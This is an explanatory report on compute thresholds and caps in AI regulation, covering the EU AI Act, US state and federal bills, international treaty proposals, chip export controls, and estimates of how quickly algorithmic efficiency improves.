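# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the incentive to improve algorithmic efficiency

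## Training compute and why laws count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Lawmakers have begun to use it to decide which models deserve attention, by setting compute thresholds above which training is still lawful but brings legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts by default as a possible source of systemic risk, and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

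Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year. A law that counts operations may give developers another reason to use fewer of them.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip makers advertise speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) give an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one chip running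 for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no information about the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The network first makes a prediction for each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about four more.

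Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure. A single A100 running at full speed would need nearly 4,000 years to do that much computation. The shortcut also works for older models. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

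The formula is still an approximation, since it leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a text to one another. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), puts attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it covers. Some newer networks, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters, as the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026) do.

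There is also some disagreement about which operations to count. Most usually occur during pre-training, the long main run in which the model learns to predict text. Shorter post-training stages then teach it to follow instructions or reason better. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because developers repeat the later stages many times. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

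The other method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed the chips actually achieved. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, this difference hardly matters for most models, but it could determine whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it.

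### What more compute buys

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, regularities researchers found by training many models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of their models, meaning the error in predicting the next token, and found that it fell smoothly as compute rose. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, and the pattern held over about eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A developer therefore needs ten times the operations to reduce loss by 11%, and another tenfold increase to reduce it by 11% again.

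The curve applies when the developer divides compute sensibly between network size and training text. A huge network trained on too little text wastes compute, and so does a small network trained on far more text than it can absorb. The same curve is also not guaranteed to continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

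Loss is a technical quantity, and what concerns a regulator is capability: what the model can do. The two move together, though less tidily. Meta's Llama 3 family gives a feel for it. By the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate, the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters took about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3. (Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones in post-training, so the comparison flatters the small models somewhat.)

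Particular skills can also appear abruptly. Smaller versions of GPT-3 were close to useless at arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that accepts only exactly right answers hides gradual improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that exactly right answers are often what matters. Either way, a regulator can use training compute to judge a model's general ability fairly well, but not to tell reliably whether it can do a specific dangerous thing.

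### Better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper chips

A scaling law describes a particular training method. When the method improves, the whole curve shifts, and reaching the same capability takes fewer operations. The improvement may come from a better network design, a better training procedure or cleaner data. Such improvements raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute.

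Suppose that a certain level of capability takes 10^25 FLOP to reach in 2023, and that better methods reach it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by 2025. Algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer in 2025 can either rebuild the 2023 model with a quarter of the compute or use the full 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP with 2023 methods. The new model's effective compute is then 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year, here 2023.

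In the first case, the developer's model falls below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with no loss of capability. In the second, the model uses the same amount of training compute as the 2023 model but is much more capable.

Effective compute is in principle better to regulate than training compute, but calculating it requires choosing a measure of capability. A technique that saves three quarters of the operations by one measure, or at one scale, may save less at another scale or by another measure. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because there is no standard way to calculate it and outsiders would need access to developers' private details.

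The difference between algorithmic efficiency and hardware progress is crucial for a law that counts FLOP, but people often confuse the two. For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP might last 100 days and cost $7 million in chip rental. The duration is invented, and the cost is Heim and Koessler's rough estimate, which they admit is optimistic.

| Change | Training compute | Duration | Chip rental |
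|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 100 days | $7 million |
| Algorithm that needs half the operations | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 50 days | $3.5 million |
| Chips twice as fast, same hourly price | 10^25 FLOP | 50 days | $3.5 million |
| Same chips at half the hourly price | 10^25 FLOP | 100 days | $3.5 million |

The three improvements have the same effect on the cost of training, but only the better algorithm reduces the FLOP count. It is therefore the only one that can move a model of a given capability from above a compute threshold to below it.

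Even the drafting of the AI Act is unclear here. It tells the European Commission to amend the threshold in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding. Better hardware does not change the capability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. It lets more developers afford to train one, which may be a separate reason to raise the threshold.

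### Why regulators settled on compute

Heim and Koessler list nearly the same advantages of counting training compute as the Institute for Law and AI does. The most important is that compute correlates with capability, since there would otherwise be no reason to count it. Most of the others are practical and are clearest when compute is compared with alternative measures.

Tests of what a model can do are a difficult basis for a legal threshold. Researchers have no agreed set of tests, small changes in a question's wording can shift the result, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also tune a model to do badly on a known test. Counting parameters is easier, but developers can change the number without changing the model's capability much, for instance by pruning a finished network. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data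 in one figure. That was part of its appeal to the European Commission, which wanted a single quantity that developers can estimate rather than a list of tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Training compute can also be estimated before there is a model to test, because a developer about to rent thousands of chips has already worked out how many operations it will need. Erben and colleagues infer from the limited public information that a developer would normally know, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that the model will cross a threshold. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

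Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute a developer used to train a model. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and a record of chip-hours shows roughly how much computing a customer did without exposing the data or the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compute claims, finds that existing rules rely on developers' own reports and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical check.

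Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip rental, before salaries and failed experiments. University groups and most start-ups spend far less than that, though a fixed threshold will spare fewer of them as chips get cheaper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing advanced AI, says only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year. A regulator with a small staff can oversee that many.

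However, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked only by a chain of loose correlations: compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on who has access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. When researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents.

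The link between pre-training and capability has also weakened since Heim and Koessler wrote. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. They say they would not have predicted this a year earlier.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler, like the Institute for Law and AI, want the threshold to work as a first filter. Crossing it should alert the regulator to a model and require the developer to examine the model closely. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. US environmental regulators similarly require a full risk assessment when a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Later assessments mostly support this view, but less strongly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute,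 if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts it as a useful pre-screen at the training stage but argues that it cannot govern what happens to a model afterwards.

A compute threshold can be a crude filter and still work, provided that the models it should catch cannot easily evade it. Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to evade because, with a given algorithm, a developer cannot reduce compute without reducing capability. Developers also improve their algorithms, but Heim and Koessler regard the resulting efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair as long as those gains would have happened without the law. Erben and colleagues argue that thresholds "inherently create selective pressure toward compute-efficient approaches". Yet compute already costs money, and developers were looking for ways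 to use less of it well before legislatures took an interest. It is therefore an open question how much a legal threshold adds to the existing incentive.

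## Compute rules in force and proposed: thresholds, caps and chip limits

How much a law adds to the incentive to improve algorithmic efficiency depends partly on the kind of rule it contains. A compute threshold, as in the AI Act, imposes duties on developers who exceed it but leaves training lawful. A compute cap prohibits developers from using more than a set amount of training compute. A chip limit restricts which AI chips, or how many, a developer can obtain. Thresholds and chip limits are already in force. No cap on training compute is in force anywhere, although four treaty proposals and one bill in the US Congress contain one.

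### The cost of one more FLOP

Renting chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so making the run 1% longer adds about $700,000. Without any rule, the price per FLOP is the same for runs of every size, so a developer that pays p dollars per FLOP pays pF for a run of F FLOP. Each kind of rule changes that total differently.

| Rule | Cost of a run of F FLOP |
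|---|---|
| None | pF |
| Threshold at T, with duties that cost D | pF up to T, and pF + D above it |
| Cap at K | pF up to K, and no lawful run above it |
| Chip limit | qF, where q is higher than p |

Suppose a law sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and its duties cost a developer $5 million (an invented figure). Extending a run 1% beyond the threshold costs $5.7 million, of which $700,000 is for the extra compute and the rest is for the duties. The next 1% costs only $700,000. Except at the threshold, the law doesn't change the cost of adding compute. Economists use the term "notch" for a point where a small increase in a regulated quantity causes a jump in cost.

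With a cap at 10^26, a law-abiding developer cannot buy that extra 1% at any price. Below the cap, nothing changes.

A chip limit affects training runs of every size. If a developer can get only so many chips, even a small run takes chip time away from experiments and serving users. The scarcity may lead to higher rental prices, a smuggler's premium or a long wait. US export controls on AI chips for China are the best-known chip limit in force, and the government keeps adjusting them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. In November the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

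A licensing rule can be a threshold or a cap, depending on how the regulator decides applications. For example, a statute might prohibit training a model above 10^25 FLOP without a licence. If the regulator grants a licence to everyone who meets published conditions, the rule is a threshold, because developers can train models as large as they like once they have applied, put the required safeguards in place and waited for approval. If the regulator refuses every application, the rule is a cap. A new official taking over the licensing office could therefore turn one into the other without amending the statute.

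### Two European thresholds

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Act's main compute threshold. Article 51 presumes such capabilities once training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. Article 52 allows the provider to argue, in the same notification, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. A provider that crosses the threshold must therefore notify the Commission and will probably also have to meet testing, security and reporting duties.

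The Commission set the lower threshold in guidelines issued on 18 July 2025. Under these, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, images or video. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Both sets of duties have applied since August 2025.

In Meta's Llama 3 family, the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters fall between the two European thresholds. The 405-billion version is above both but well below the 10^26 FLOP that American legislators use. The tenfold difference between the higher European threshold and the American one greatly affects how many models are covered. Rijo cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. Far fewer were above 10^26.

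### 10^26 in the American states

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from the 2023 reporting rule in Executive Order 14110, which also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By the time the order was revoked in January 2025, the higher threshold had become customary. California, New York and Illinois have all adopted it.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its definition of a frontier developer, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore come under the law before its training run reaches the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework,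 a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 differs from the original and uses California's compute threshold and revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the thresholds in Illinois's SB 315 as "materially identical" to California's and New York's. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

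The Illinois law is the strictest of the three. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the main difference is that large developers must undergo a yearly independent audit starting in January 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to report problems.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, places few duties on a developer with little revenue that crosses the 10^26 threshold, most of which a careful company would carry out anyway. The developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

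A large developer has much more to do, but most of the work is per company rather than per model. One framework covers all its models above the line, and the audit is annual regardless of how many there are. Each additional model requires a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments. Compliance should therefore cost a large developer considerably more for its first model above 10^26 than for its second. In the formula above, D is largest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has never trained a model that large, and there are few such companies.

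Utah's HB 286 used the same compute threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The state laws that did pass also face opposition. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order is not a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override state laws over the past year has been a statute.

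### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a compute threshold. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Three proposals would set a federal threshold, all at 10^26.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit models above the compute threshold to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

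In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combines the compute threshold with two revenue tests. A company that earns $50 million a year or less is not a frontier developer, however large its model, and a frontier developer that earns more than $500 million is classed as a large one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by independent verification organisations. The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, and this provision drew most of the attention.

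The two representatives then turned the part on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. The bill text on Trahan's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), misprints the threshold in its definition as "10✖26" operations, which read literally is 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure of 10^26.

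The bill would create three tiers of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

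This is mostly an ordinary threshold, since nobody needs permission to train. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a particular model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Such an order would prohibit training. The finding of risk would trigger it, not the number of operations, but the power covers only models above 10^26 operations. A developer that crosses the threshold therefore also takes on the chance, probably small, that the government will stop its work.

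H.R. 9925 is still in committee and is being revised. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would let state laws stricter than the federal one survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte. All of these bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

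### Proposed caps

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the closest thing to a compute cap in any legislature (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of the compute used. It would also impose a temporary pause based on compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems of at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

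During the pause, 10^25 would be a cap. Afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need a government licence to develop advanced models, and the rule's severity would depend on how often the department granted one. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill are in committee. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before models are released, so the bill has little prospect of becoming law in 2026. The AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger notification and safety duties, whereas the bill would make it illegal to train a model above that threshold in the US, at least during the pause.

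The other caps come from proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce such agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which set compute levels. Training is prohibited above what the study calls a "strict" threshold, which this report calls a cap. Above a lower, "regulated" level, training is lawful but requires a licence or is monitored.

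The proposed caps on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would prohibit it above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

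The proposals have different aims. All 33 models in Epoch's count are above the two lower caps, so Scher's and Al Ramiah's agreements would ban training at a scale developers had already reached by mid-2025. A cap of 10^27 would allow much larger training runs. Llama 3.1 405B would have been illegal to train under the first two agreements and would have needed a licence under the other two.

The proposals also set different compute levels. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of what was used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and would cap post-training separately at 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre would start requiring licences at 10^25 FLOP. Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, their agreements would work as thresholds if the authorities issued licences freely, and more like caps if they issued few.

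Three of the proposals also limit hardware. Miotti would prohibit computing clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre those faster than 10^20. These speed limits in effect cap the number of chips a developer may run together, at about 32,000 of the A100s described earlier under Miotti's proposal and 320,000 under Aguirre's. A cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed would take 116 days to reach the prohibited total of 10^27 FLOP. At Miotti's maximum it would take more than three years, so his speed limit would stop most developers long before they reached his limit on the total. Scher and colleagues would set a much lower threshold, monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them would take about two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

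| Rule | Kind | Line in training FLOP | What applies above the line | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Threshold | 10^25 | Notify the Commission; test, secure and report incidents, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In force |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | Threshold | 10^23 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | In use |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Threshold | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
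| California SB 53 | Threshold | 10^26 | Incident reports; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Threshold | 10^26 | Much as in California, with the same revenue test | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Threshold | 10^26 | As in California, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Threshold | 10^26 | Safety plan and incident reports | Died in the state Senate |
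| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Threshold | 10^26 | Federal evaluation before deployment | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Threshold | 10^26, with revenue above $50 million | Transparency, incident reports, outside verification | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Threshold | 10^26 | Three tiers of duty, by revenue and AI spending | In committee; under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Cap, then licensing | 10^25 | No training during the pause; authorisation afterwards | In committee |
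| Scher and colleagues | Cap | 10^24 | Prohibition; monitoring from 10^22 | Treaty proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Cap | 10^25 | Prohibition | Treaty proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | Cap | 10^27 | Prohibition; licensing from 10^25 | Treaty proposal |
| Aguirre | Cap | 10^27 | Prohibition; licensing from 10^25 | Treaty proposal |
| US export controls | Chip limit | None; depends on chip and buyer | Sale needs approval | In force |

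### Why caps need chip limits

A threshold can rely on developers to report themselves, since reporting only subjects them to some extra duties. The temptation to cheat is greater under a cap, which requires a developer or a government to give up a more capable model altogether. The proposed agreements therefore depend on controlling the chips. Scher's and Al Ramiah's would also limit chip production and restrict who may buy chipmaking machines.

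Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking every new chip, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to be feasible because inspectors can monitor chips individually and a handful of companies make all the advanced ones. Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

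Satellites can usually detect a facility with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and it assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the building. In that analysis, a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it, but the test included only four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting facilities than this analysis suggests.

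Even so, the level of the cap matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^19 FLOP per second, so they would take about three years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a little over a day to exceed one of 10^24. The 100 chips in the shipping container would take about four months to exceed the lower cap. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of full speed, so all these times would be two to three times as long, but the comparison would hardly change. Small hidden facilities are therefore unlikely to exceed a cap of 10^27, but enforcing a cap of 10^24 depends on inspectors finding nearly all of them.

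A government might therefore prefer a high cap, but it may not be able to keep one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect dangerous capabilities to require less compute as algorithms improve. An agreement meant to prevent those capabilities would then have to lower its cap over time, towards the range where violations are hardest to detect. How soon the cap would reach that range depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises.

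## Algorithmic efficiency and how fast it has risen

Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency rises each year range from 3 to 60 times (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). A developer can match a year-old model with a third of the FLOP at the low end of that range, and with less than 2% at the high end. The estimates differ partly because data is limited and partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

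### How researchers measure it

The simplest method starts by fixing a capability, such as a score of 70 on some exam. The researcher then looks for the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fits a line through those records. The models and figures in this example are invented:

| Model | Year | Score | Training FLOP | New record for a score of 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
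| A | 2022 | 70 | 10^24 | Yes |
| B | 2023 | 71 | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| C | 2023 | 78 | 2 × 10^24 | No, it used more than A |
| D | 2024 | 61 | 5 × 10^22 | No, it scored too low |
| E | 2024 | 72 | 8 × 10^22 | Yes |
| F | 2025 | 70 | 2.5 × 10^22 | Yes |

The record falls by a factor of 40 over three years. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the best-fit line through the four records drops by 0.55 a year. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rises by a factor of about 3.6 (10^0.55) each year, so the compute needed for a score of 70 halves every six and a half months.

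That result depends on only four models. If model F had used 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the estimate would be 5.8 times a year instead of 3.6. Real estimates often depend on just as few models, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

The alternative is to write an equation that links capability, compute and release date, and fit it to all the models at once. This uses models like C and D, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how accurate the equation is.

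The example measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers also want to measure frontier progress, which is how far improved methods raise the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They cannot observe this directly, because it depends on how well the methods of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2025, and no developer ran that experiment. They have to extrapolate from scaling curves.

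### Image recognition and early language models

The first well-known estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

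Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such a result depends heavily on the choice of target. If the target is easy, early models can reach it just by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. Early models might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes better algorithms seem to explain almost everything. Hernandez and Brown thought that 44 might be a strong underestimate, because their count begins only when a model first reaches the target and leaves out all the earlier work that made the capability possible.

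For language models, the standard figure is 3 times a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who fitted an equation to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a later model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. The growth rate that best fitted the data implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

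That often-cited estimate covers only pre-training and is uncertain. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 64 times a year, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. By Whitfill's argument, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

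### Estimates for recent models

It is hard to follow one capability for long, because a benchmark (a standard test for models) often becomes too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. Many of the models had taken several of the same tests, so 1,324 scores were enough to place them all. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

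The next step was to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods:

C = k × ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models within a family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, which Meta trained with the same recipe. The average over three Llama families was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model whose compute they knew, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. The amount of compute that would have produced the same gain is

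e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so a year of better methods was worth about as much as six times the compute.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only four models in each family. If k is low, more compute adds little capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across the three families, the 95% intervals run from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

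Other reasonable choices also change the rate. Estimating k from all models at once lowers it to 2.7 times a year, although the authors expect that method to be biased downwards. An ordinary regression raises it to 20. When they instead fitted lines through record-setting models, as in the invented example, they got rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They also give an example of how badly such lines can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and had used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold saving per month over a year gives an improvement of more than 200 million times.

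The highest of the main estimates is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year. Its author is Scher, whose proposed international agreement would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. He took compute figures from Epoch and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he fitted a line to the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of the lines gives 16 times a year, and an average using his subjective weights gives 57.

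The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, on the forum LessWrong, gives the individual lines, and their rates vary widely. The rate is 9-fold a year at an index score of 20, 210-fold at 25, and about 30,000-fold at 45, where the line is based on six models released within seven months. Without the line at 45, the weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25, while the median would stay at about 16, so the median is the safer figure to use.

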